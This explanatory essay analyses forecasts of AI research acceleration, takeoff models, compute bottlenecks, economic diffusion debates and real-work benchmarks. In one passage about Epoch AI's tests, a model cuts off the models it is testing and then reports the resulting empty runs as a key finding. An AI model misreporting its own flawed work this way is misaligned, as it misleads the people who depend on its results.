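Tadepalli next argues that a large uplift has absurd consequences. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. The compute figure follows from Redwood's weights, since cutting compute to 9% of its original level (7^(−0.55/0.45)) cancels a sevenfold gain in labor. The staff figure follows if research speed grows with the square root of headcount, because 1/49 of the staff would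 then work at one-seventh of the speed.

This result depends heavily on the square root. If output grew in direct proportion to headcount, the same 7x would be worth 86% of the staff, which sounds less extreme. Researchers have also never faced such a choice, so their disbelief is limited evidence. Still, losing nine-tenths of a company's experiments is a large loss, and someone who believes the 7x figure should be willing to say that AI is worth it.

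The OpenAI answers allow a more direct comparison. Giving up 30% of compute implies a labor uplift of 0.7^(−0.45/0.55), or 1.34x, and giving up 40% of headcount implies 1.29x under the square-root rule. Both support Tadepalli's figure of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 1.10x as fast.

But the baseline in the question was GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that was already a capable coding agent. The 1.3x is the gain from frontier AI on top of whatever GPT-5.2 provided, while the 7x Tadepalli compares it with is the gain over having no AI. If GPT-5.2 gave, say, 1.5x, the total would be about 2x. To reach 5.3x, GPT-5.2 would have to give about 4x, which is hard to believe given the evidence from late 2025. So the different baseline explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. OpenAI may also be getting less from AI than Anthropic is. Tadepalli expects the true uplift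 to be above 1.3x, though not by much.

His account of the 7x also contains a slip or a missing step. He says Redwood's model converts the 7x into an overall acceleration of about 1.6x, but the simple formula gives 2.3x. The lower number makes sense if he was allowing for ideas getting harder to find, as Cotra does. Without that allowance, an uplift smaller than 7x is enough to explain METR's result, and the trades he finds absurd become less extreme.

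Tadepalli's last argument is that Google DeepMind caught up. Six months earlier, its best public model had looked far weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and many observers expected those two companies to stay ahead because they had better AI for their own research. DeepMind then released Gemini 4 models that compete with the best. Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If a company with weaker internal AI can close the gap, then AI assistance with research may not yet determine which company leads.

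This is weaker evidence than the argument about compute. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models, which are hard to judge from public releases. Google also has enormous computing resources, and a follower can copy methods that the leaders had to discover. DeepMind could have caught up for these reasons even if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic. Its success is mainly evidence against the idea that a small lead in AI research tools soon becomes permanent.

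METR's result also surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula both sides use, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. A forecaster who shared that expectation should move only part of the way toward METR's figure, because the AECI estimate depends so much on the analysis and little of the other evidence is public.

Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much compute it has used for experiments in each quarter since 2024. If compute use stayed on trend, a true doubling of progress would imply a labor uplift of about 5x, or more if ideas have become harder to find. If compute use grew as fast as the labor uplift, the same doubling would imply an uplift of about 2.5x, much closer to the 2x that technical workers reported to METR.

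## Modeling what happens once AI does the research

If AI doubles the pace of research, the pace may stay doubled, keep rising or fall back. Which happens depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find. Most takeoff models are versions of one equation that describes this relationship.

### The growth equation

Let *S* be the level of a company's software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be its research effort. Then:

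growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

*k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and it is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. With a fixed staff, *E* stays the same while *S* rises, so growth slows. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this kind in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

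AI changes this because software can do the research. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. *E* then rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(*a*−*b*). Growth speeds up if *a* is greater than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this version of the equation as something of a lower bound, because it counts only additional researchers and AI could also make its successors smarter.

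For example, if *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. With the values swapped, it takes about 7% more. If the first doubling takes four months:

| | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = *b* | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 doublings | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| First 10 doublings (1,024-fold) | 30 months | 40 months | 56 months |
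| Length of the 11th doubling | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |

The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first year. By the 11th doubling, growth is four times as fast in the first case as in the last.

Researchers usually estimate which case applies by comparing past progress with past research effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the ratio *a*/*b* the returns to research effort, or *r*, and report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about 18 months.

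The example above also has a ratio of 1.2, but it reaches a tenfold pace much later. The wait for that pace is 0.9 ÷ ((*a* − *b*) × *g*), where *g* is the continuous growth rate at the start. With a first doubling of four months, *g* is about 2 a year, so the wait is four and a half years. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents and on the starting rate. A forecaster who has only an estimate of *r* therefore can't say how long a takeoff would last. The estimates of *r* are also based on research done by people, and nobody knows whether they hold for a workforce made up of AI.

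Even below the threshold, automation could have a large effect. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the compute one leading developer has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating after that.

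### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed version of the same equation. Its model divides the path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, into three stages.

1. **To the Automated Coder (AC).** As effective compute rises, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, so the ones left to people hold up the rest. If people still do 5% of the work at the old speed, for instance, the total speedup cannot exceed 20x.
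2. **From AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Code is now plentiful. Progress depends mainly on how many experiments the company can run and on its research taste, which determines how much it learns from them.
3. **From SAR to superintelligence.** Human researchers no longer add anything. Progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

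The model multiplies research taste by the number of experiments a company can run. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher in the top 0.1% has a taste of 3.7. The same chips therefore produce 3.7 times as much research effort when the top researcher chooses the experiments.

In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose research taste is worse than its own, and the company's overall taste is the average of everyone left. This average rises slowly at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once most projects rely on the AI's judgment. Averaging may understate what a company's best people contribute, since a few of them set the direction for everyone else.

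The model extends the same curve beyond the human range. An AI twice as far above the median as that top researcher would have a taste of 3.7², or about 14, a level nobody has observed in a researcher. The AI Futures Project has some support for the shape of the curve within the human range, from a survey of 12 people.

AI's research taste may already be improving quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves by about a tenth. The results are probably weaker evidence of how well AI can choose a research direction whose benefits may take months to appear.

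The third stage has a threshold much like the one in the simple equation. If each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of research taste, taste alone can keep progress accelerating when *m* is greater than *b*. Lifland's original settings gave this a 38% chance.

### How long a takeoff might last

With Lifland's original settings, the model's median time from AC to superintelligence was five years. Both forecasters expected a faster takeoff, with medians of two years for Lifland and one and a half for Kokotajlo.

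A rough shape for the uncertainty turns those medians into probabilities. If it were lognormal with σ = 1, which is an assumption and not a setting from the model, the figures would be:

| | Median | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2 years | 24% | 66% |
| Kokotajlo | 1.5 years | 34% | 76% |

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead adjusted the model's estimates of takeoff length, the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). He gave equal chances to no upper limit and to limits of ten, five and two years, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and building hardware. In a quarter of cases he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays the model may have missed.

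The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply a shorter takeoff. Someone who gives SAR an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and TED-AI a 50% chance, must expect TED-AI to follow SAR within a year in at least five-eighths of the cases where SAR arrives by then.

The forecasters reached their new dates partly by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's evidence on how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. Those simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for SAR, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters also required a smaller speedup in May 2026, the filtered simulations gave later dates.

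Filtering is risky when a model fits the evidence this badly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached the November speedup. The surviving runs have unusual settings, which also determine what happens next in those runs. If something else caused the speedup, such as extra experiment compute, the surviving runs could match it and still be wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for what the model had got wrong but came to no strong conclusion.

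### The time needed to train a successor

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model let software improvements take effect without waiting for a new training run. The forecasters then began simulating the leading model's training explicitly, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely.

The simple equation has the same flaw. When *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of them would take only five years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the *generation time*, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, shrinks toward zero fast enough. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of improvements can happen by any date.

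Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. Companies can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model after its main training run or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much time either can save.

Growth can still be fast enough for a takeoff within a year if each generation of models takes a minimum time to train. Suppose a company trains a new model every three months, and successive models multiply the level of its software by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The software improves 1,024-fold over the year, even though the training cycles never get shorter. A fixed training time does rule out infinite growth in a finite time, and it would make progress arrive in larger jumps.

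### Models that start elsewhere

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden published a model in 2025 that starts when AI has taken over all AI research. Its main inputs are the initial speedup, the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They put about a 60% chance on more than three years of progress happening in under one year, and about 20% on more than ten years. These probabilities assume full automation has already happened, so a forecaster needs another model to estimate when that will be.

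Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, covers a wider feedback loop. Investment buys compute, compute lets AI automate more tasks across the economy, and the extra output pays for more investment. This loop is slower because it requires building chips and power plants, but the stock of hardware can grow. GATE is therefore more useful for modeling a takeoff that spreads through the economy than one inside a single company.

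The inputs to these models vary in quality. The estimates of *r* come from measured progress, although researchers have to estimate much of the effort behind it. The AI Futures Project set the roles of labor and compute using estimates of how human researchers would perform with unlimited coding labor, or with ten times more or less compute. Davidson and Houlden used judgment for the initial speedup and the limits of software. Epoch AI draws on economic research and its own compute data for GATE.

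One check on these models is to remove their most speculative parts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a deliberately conservative version of the AI Futures Model that doesn't require full coding automation or superhuman research taste. At the growth rates of early 2026, its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research was late 2032. In most simulations, research output rose 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. In these models, very powerful AI arrives later without superhuman taste, but still within the medium term.

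### Which parts of the loop look stronger

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links: more capable AI adds research labor, more labor increases research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He concludes that METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward.

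The link from capability to labor has gained the most support. A moderate rise in ECI accompanied a large rise in useful research labor. Chan and colleagues report a similar change in Anthropic's own figures, where the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Davidson thinks the link from effort to capability is only a little stronger than he had believed. Part of the recent speedup came from the same effort producing more progress, for example through reinforcement learning. The more someone doubts that AI labor caused the speedup, the more of it they should attribute to this link. Anyone who accepts that progress has become faster must revise their view of at least one part of the loop.

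The link from labor to total effort is still in dispute because research also needs experiments, and those need chips.

### Could compute hold it back?

Suppose research output depends on labor and experiment compute in this way:

output = (½ × labor^*ρ* + ½ × compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

All three quantities equal 1 before AI contributes, and *ρ* measures how easily labor can replace compute. As *ρ* approaches zero, this becomes the equal-weights rule that Cotra used, √(labor × compute). When *ρ* is negative, output has a ceiling that only more compute can raise. If compute stays on its old trend, so that only labor rises above 1:

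| *ρ* | 10x labor | 100x labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| −0.155 | 2.9x | 6.7x | 87x |
| −0.5 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x |
| −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

The AI Futures Model's median for *ρ* is −0.155, a mild constraint. Its estimate of the ceiling, the pace of research with unlimited coding labor, is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times normal.

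Davidson argues that recent evidence rules out the strictest version of the objection, because progress has sped up as labor accelerated, even though compute did not. In the table, a *ρ* of −1 could not produce the 2.5-fold speedup in algorithms that Cotra's calculation requires. A *ρ* of −0.5 could, with a labor uplift of about 14x, but the ceiling would be only 1.6 times higher than that speedup. Davidson considers this kind of bottleneck, which appears a little later, the most plausible.

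His argument also assumes that compute growth stayed on trend, which Tadepalli doubts for experiment compute. If Anthropic doubled its experiment compute relative to trend, the ceiling in the last row rises from 2x to 4x, and even the strictest version fits the evidence again.

People who expect a fast takeoff have two main replies. One is research taste, which the AI Futures Model applies on top of this formula. Better research choices get more out of the same chips, so taste can raise output past the ceiling. However, researchers develop taste by running experiments, and it may go out of date as methods change, so taste could also depend on compute.

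The other is that many experiments can be small. If a result on a small model predicts what will work on a large one, a company can test thousands of ideas with a small part of its compute. If useful tests have to grow along with the largest training runs, the company runs out of compute much sooner. Chan and colleagues report that in that case, according to the limited data available, AI could not sustain an explosion through software alone. Nobody has established whether tests have to grow this way. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and better methods might let them extrapolate further. But some algorithms show their advantage only at large scale, so more research on small models might never find them.

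### Do returns diminish too fast?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence. He reasons that steady progress takes exponentially more resources, so a company may need better AI just to maintain its current pace.

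The growth equation shows how this could happen. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, research effort has to grow in proportion to *S*^0.83 to keep the growth rate constant. If software improves 3× a year, effort must grow about 2.5× a year. If staff and experiment compute count equally, 1.6× annual growth in staff and 4× in compute would supply that much. So far, companies may have kept up the pace mostly by hiring people and buying chips. If compute growth slows, AI labor will have to make up the shortfall before it can speed up software progress.

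*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the loop closer to sustaining itself than Naam does, though he draws on the same model. It calculates the loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its links. In its calibration, the loop sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself, and the return per point has been rising.

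More recent figures do not settle whether AI has crossed the threshold. Reported uplift at Anthropic tripled from 4x to 12x between April and October 2026. Research productivity rose by 17% per ECI point if the company's models gained seven points in that time, the pace of the public index, but by only 8% per point if they gained 14, which fits METR's estimate of a doubled pace. The October figure also comes from informal polls, so even the direction is uncertain.

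One reply to Naam is that the loop can be weak now and strong later. While people still do part of the research, better software speeds up only the automated part. Under full automation it speeds up everything, and the estimates of *r* above 1 apply to that case. Naam also cited the lack of any visible runaway acceleration, but he was writing in September, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and that evidence is now weaker. Still, a doubled pace that needs rapidly growing inputs is consistent with his view, and he has a good case that there is little direct evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

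Naam and his opponents agree that it would help if companies published how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and how many of their technical advances come from AI.

### From AI research to everything else

The step from SAR to TED-AI is easy to overlook in a fast takeoff. An AI that surpasses every AI researcher still has to become as good as the best doctors, lawyers and engineers. The AI Futures Model treats this as further progress along the same scale. Tadepalli objects that people who expect a long wait usually dispute this step, arguing that an AI needs data from other fields and that better AI research may not produce it. METR's assessment concerns the automation of AI research, so it has little bearing on that disagreement.

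AI research is unusually well suited for AI to learn because a model can change a training method and test whether the change worked. Chan and colleagues note that advances in biology might depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones.

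One reply is that human experts learn their professions from far less data than current models use, so much better learning methods must be possible, and a superhuman researcher would be well placed to find them. Another is that models already learn mathematics and coding partly from their own checked attempts, and AI could build simulated tasks for other kinds of work. A third is that a company could buy data from experts before SAR arrives. But each reply depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Lifland guesses that including data in the model would make its forecast dates a little later, and later still if synthetic data turns out to be a poor substitute.

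The forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on TED-AI following soon after SAR. If SAR arrives in July 2027, AI has less than six months to reach expert level in virtually every other field before 2028. If collecting data from those fields takes a year, SAR would have to arrive by the end of 2026 to meet that date. The chance of TED-AI before 2028 would then fall to nearly zero, though the forecast for SAR would not change.

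## From capability to work and the economy

A forecaster who knows what AI will be able to do still has to predict how it will affect work and the economy. Firms have to turn a capability into a product, check that it works, and reorganize jobs around it, and any of these steps can take longer than the research did.

### From a capable model to higher output

The value of a reliable AI depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours. She gives it to an AI, checks the result, and does the task herself if the AI has failed. Her expected time is the checking time plus eight hours multiplied by the chance that the AI fails.

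| AI's success rate | If checking takes 1 hour | If checking takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours (1.6x as fast) | 8 hours (no gain) |
| 80% | 2.6 hours (3.1x) | 5.6 hours (1.4x) |
| 95% | 1.4 hours (5.7x) | 4.4 hours (1.8x) |
| 100% | 1 hour (8x) | 4 hours (2x) |

If a worker needs four hours to check a task that would take her eight hours to do, even an AI that never fails only doubles her speed until she trusts it enough to stop checking. Work whose quality is hard to judge, such as a research plan, may therefore change much later than work that a computer can test.

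Most jobs also include things AI cannot yet do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's newest model is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. The other tasks limit how much AI can speed up the whole job, just as waiting for experiments limits how much it can speed up AI research.

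Better models don't shorten some delays. A hospital may need a licensed doctor to approve a decision, however accurate the AI is. Experienced staff may also know things that nobody has written down for an AI to learn. Ford rehired about 300 veteran engineers after AI tools failed to fix its quality problems (Revell, 2026, *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*). It then came top of an industry quality study for the first time in years.

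Forecasters often project adoption with an S-curve, in which the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow at a steady rate. Going from 10% of firms to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which takes 6.3 doublings. That is about six years if the odds double every year, or 19 years if they double every three.

Suppose AI could cut costs by 40% on tasks that make up 30% of all labor costs (both numbers are invented). Raising adoption from 10% to 90% would then save 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 9.6% of labor costs. With the same capability, that is about 1.5% a year if adoption is fast and 0.5% a year if it is slow.

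Economists' estimates vary even more widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. Acemoglu thinks most tasks exposed to AI are low in value or can't yet be reliably automated. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. In one model of an economy after AGI, productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

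My-style arithmetic of this kind holds capability fixed while firms adopt it, which is its main weakness.

Models improve while firms are still adopting earlier ones, so the share of tasks done with AI and the saving on each can both rise. Prices also matter, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

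### AI as Normal Technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the best-known rival to the AI 2027 mainline, bases its argument mainly on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They intend the comparison as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

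*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful. Aalborg University summarizes the argument for its students as a claim that AI's effects will unfold gradually over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

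Someone with this view can accept that more compute produces better models, and even that AI speeds up AI research, but disputes the last two links in the chain, from faster research to general ability and from general ability to economic change. The newsletter Second Thoughts reduces the view to three claims: success on benchmarks and in coding will not carry over easily to messier work, adoption will be slow even where AI is useful, and AI will not become radically superhuman because the real world requires trial and error. The third claim matters most for the AI 2027 mainline because, if it is false, slow adoption by ordinary firms would not stop an AI company from building superintelligence.

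The view is hard to test with any single event. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticized people who had moved toward their position because GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product release is little evidence about the long-term path. By the same reasoning, an impressive release is little evidence against their position. The debate was still open in May 2026, when Thompson (2026) treated whether AI is "normal" as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

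The two camps wrote a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agree on. They expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and they agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also expect models to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, while perhaps still failing at mundane tasks. So a combination of high benchmark scores and failures at mundane work favors neither side.

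### What five groups expect

Karger and colleagues, several of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. Respondents first gave an overall forecast for the US economy, then forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

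The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over five years. It groups the AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Group | 2025–2029, everything considered | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
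| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The study's headline figure of around 4% growth under rapid progress is for the later period. Even the 2.5% forecast is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts Karger and colleagues compared it with. If the economists' forecasts are compounded to 2050, the economy is 25% larger under rapid progress than in their overall forecast.

The groups differ mainly over the long-run effects of very capable AI, and less over how likely it is. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. Disagreement was larger within each group than between groups. Karger and colleagues also found that, for long-run outcomes, experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast it would arrive. Better forecasts of capability would therefore leave much of their disagreement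 unresolved.

Economists most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. That explanation is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. By 2050, firms would have had twenty years to adopt AI that matched people on cost and reliability, so forecast growth of 3.5% implies that something else would limit growth. The economists were far from certain, though, and their combined forecast for 2050 under rapid progress gives a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%.

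They expected larger changes in work. The share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6% in early 2025, and their median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 55%. Karger and colleagues compared this forecast with the one for the slow scenario and attributed about 10 million lost jobs to AI.

### Benchmarks and real jobs

AI's results on tests built from professional work vary widely depending on how much of a job the tests include. In September 2025, OpenAI had expert graders compare AI and human work on about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, and Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that the best models were approaching parity. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 paid freelance projects, which took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, according to the United Nations University. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research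 finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025 and still under 5% by mid-2026. Many of these projects involve 3D modeling, video or audio, so the index is a poor guide to ordinary office work, and stronger models have come out since.

In the October round of a more recent test, Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt at each task, without help.

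The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise every piece of the models' work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about those models.

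Hong (2026) reported the November round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in a month while OpenAI's did not improve. A forecaster using only the index would have missed that difference. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it harder to save time by having AI check the work.

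A model that scores 82% may be closer to automating work than it appears, or further away. If a task has ten independent criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per criterion it meets all ten 60% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore produce a fairly sudden change in how much work a company hands over to the model.

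Epoch AI has already handed basic chart-making over to AI, and Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI can do, the average score could stay flat even as AI automates more work. The test is also small and covers one research organization. Its results are good evidence that the best models could not replace Epoch's staff in November, but they are of limited use for predicting when models will.

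### What has happened so far

The leading AI company's revenue has grown faster than in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario has that company reaching $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, and Anthropic passed that level by the end of July. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, Lifland argued that this trend should count for much more than anecdotes about firms struggling to use AI. The newsletter's author replied that revenue was extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for models as capable as the benchmarks imply.

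Both fit the present, but they can't both hold for long. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualized revenue of $105 billion, equal to about a third of 1% of US output, though many of their customers are abroad. If that revenue triples every year from August 2026, it will equal about 1% of US output in 2027, 3% in 2028 and 9% in 2029. Within three years, either revenue growth will slow sharply or AI will take a share of spending that is hard to reconcile with gradual diffusion over decades.

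The evidence on jobs was mixed when Karger and colleagues reviewed it in early 2026. One American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found similar declines, but they were unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so they may have had another cause. Another study found little change in the overall mix of occupations.

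Output showed no clear break. US growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and even a noticeable rise would say little about AI. This follows from the economists' own forecasts. For average growth to 2030, their combined 10th–90th percentile range is 0.7–4.6% with everything considered and 1.2–6.4% under rapid progress. Treating both as bell curves, the updated chance of rapid progress is:

14% × (likelihood of the observed growth under rapid progress ÷ its likelihood overall)

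Growth of 4% would raise the chance only from 14% to 15%. Growth of 5% would raise it to 30%, and growth of 6% to about 70%.

The next table shows roughly what each view implies for the end of 2028. These are inferences from the two positions, not published forecasts.

| Measure | AI 2027 mainline | AI as Normal Technology | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | Keeps at least tripling each year, across many industries | Slows once the easiest customers have bought | High, unless a chip shortage or price war causes the slowdown |
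| A fixed set of whole projects from real jobs | AI completes nearly all of them to a professional standard | AI still fails many that need judgment or context | High for capability, none for adoption |
| Hiring of young workers | Falls much further at firms that use AI heavily | Differs little between heavy and light users | Moderate, if researchers can measure each firm's use |
| GDP growth | May not have risen yet | Stays near 2–2.5% | Low |

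## Combining the parts into one distribution and one scenario

A forecaster who has estimated a range of values for each part of the forecast, from the growth of compute to the speed of adoption, can use those ranges to build a probability distribution, a scenario, or both. A probability distribution gives the chance that a milestone arrives by each date, while a scenario describes one course of events in detail. A scenario can be the best single guess about the future and still be very unlikely to happen.

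### Simulating the date

Multiplying best guesses together gives a single date but doesn't show how wrong that date might be. Many forecasters therefore use *Monte Carlo simulation*. They choose a range of values for each uncertain number, and a computer draws one value from each range at random, runs the model and records the date. It repeats this thousands of times. If 6,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone by the end of 2028, the forecast probability of reaching it by then is 60%.

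A small case can be done by hand. Suppose the doubling time of a capability is equally likely to be three, four or six months, and the milestone is equally likely to be four, six or nine doublings away. That makes nine combinations, with these waits in months:

| Doubling time | 4 doublings | 6 doublings | 9 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| 4 months | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| 6 months | 24 | 36 | 54 |

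The median wait is 24 months, the same as the two middle guesses give together. The combined distribution also gives a one-in-nine chance of arrival within a year and the same chance of a wait longer than three years.

The table assumes that the doubling time and the number of doublings needed are unrelated, which may be wrong. Fast growth on a set of test tasks could mean that the tasks are unusually easy for AI, in which case the real milestone would be more doublings away. If the shortest doubling time always goes with nine doublings and the longest with four, the waits are 27, 24 and 24 months. If the shortest goes with four and the longest with nine, they are 12, 24 and 54 months. The median is the same in every case, but the spread is 3 months with the first pairing and 42 months with the second. A computer can draw related values as easily as unrelated ones, but the forecaster has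 to estimate how closely they are related.

### Weighting several methods

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project run their model separately with each of their three methods for dating the Automated Coder (coding uplift, time horizon and revenue). Each forecaster then chooses how much weight to give each method. The result is a *mixture*, which is what a simulation would produce if it picked a method at random for each run, in proportion to the weights. With invented numbers:

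| Method | Weight | Chance of AC by the end of 2028 | Chance of no AC by the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 50% | 60% | 5% |
| Time horizon | 20% | 45% | 25% |
| Revenue | 30% | 70% | 5% |
| Mixture | 100% | 60% | 9% |

For 2028, the calculation is 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% + 0.3 × 70% = 60%. Equal weights would give 58%, so the choice of weights makes little difference here. It matters more for late arrival, where equal weights would raise the figure from 9% to 12%. The time horizon method contributes more than half of the 9% despite having a fifth of the weight.

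Averaging the methods' dates instead of their probabilities would hide disagreement. If one method points to 2028 and another to 2036, the average is 2032, a year that may be unlikely according to both.

### Adjusting the result by judgment

A simulation allows only for the errors its builders thought of. If the model lacks an important step, every run lacks it, and adding more runs does not correct the omission. Forecasters therefore often adjust the output by hand.

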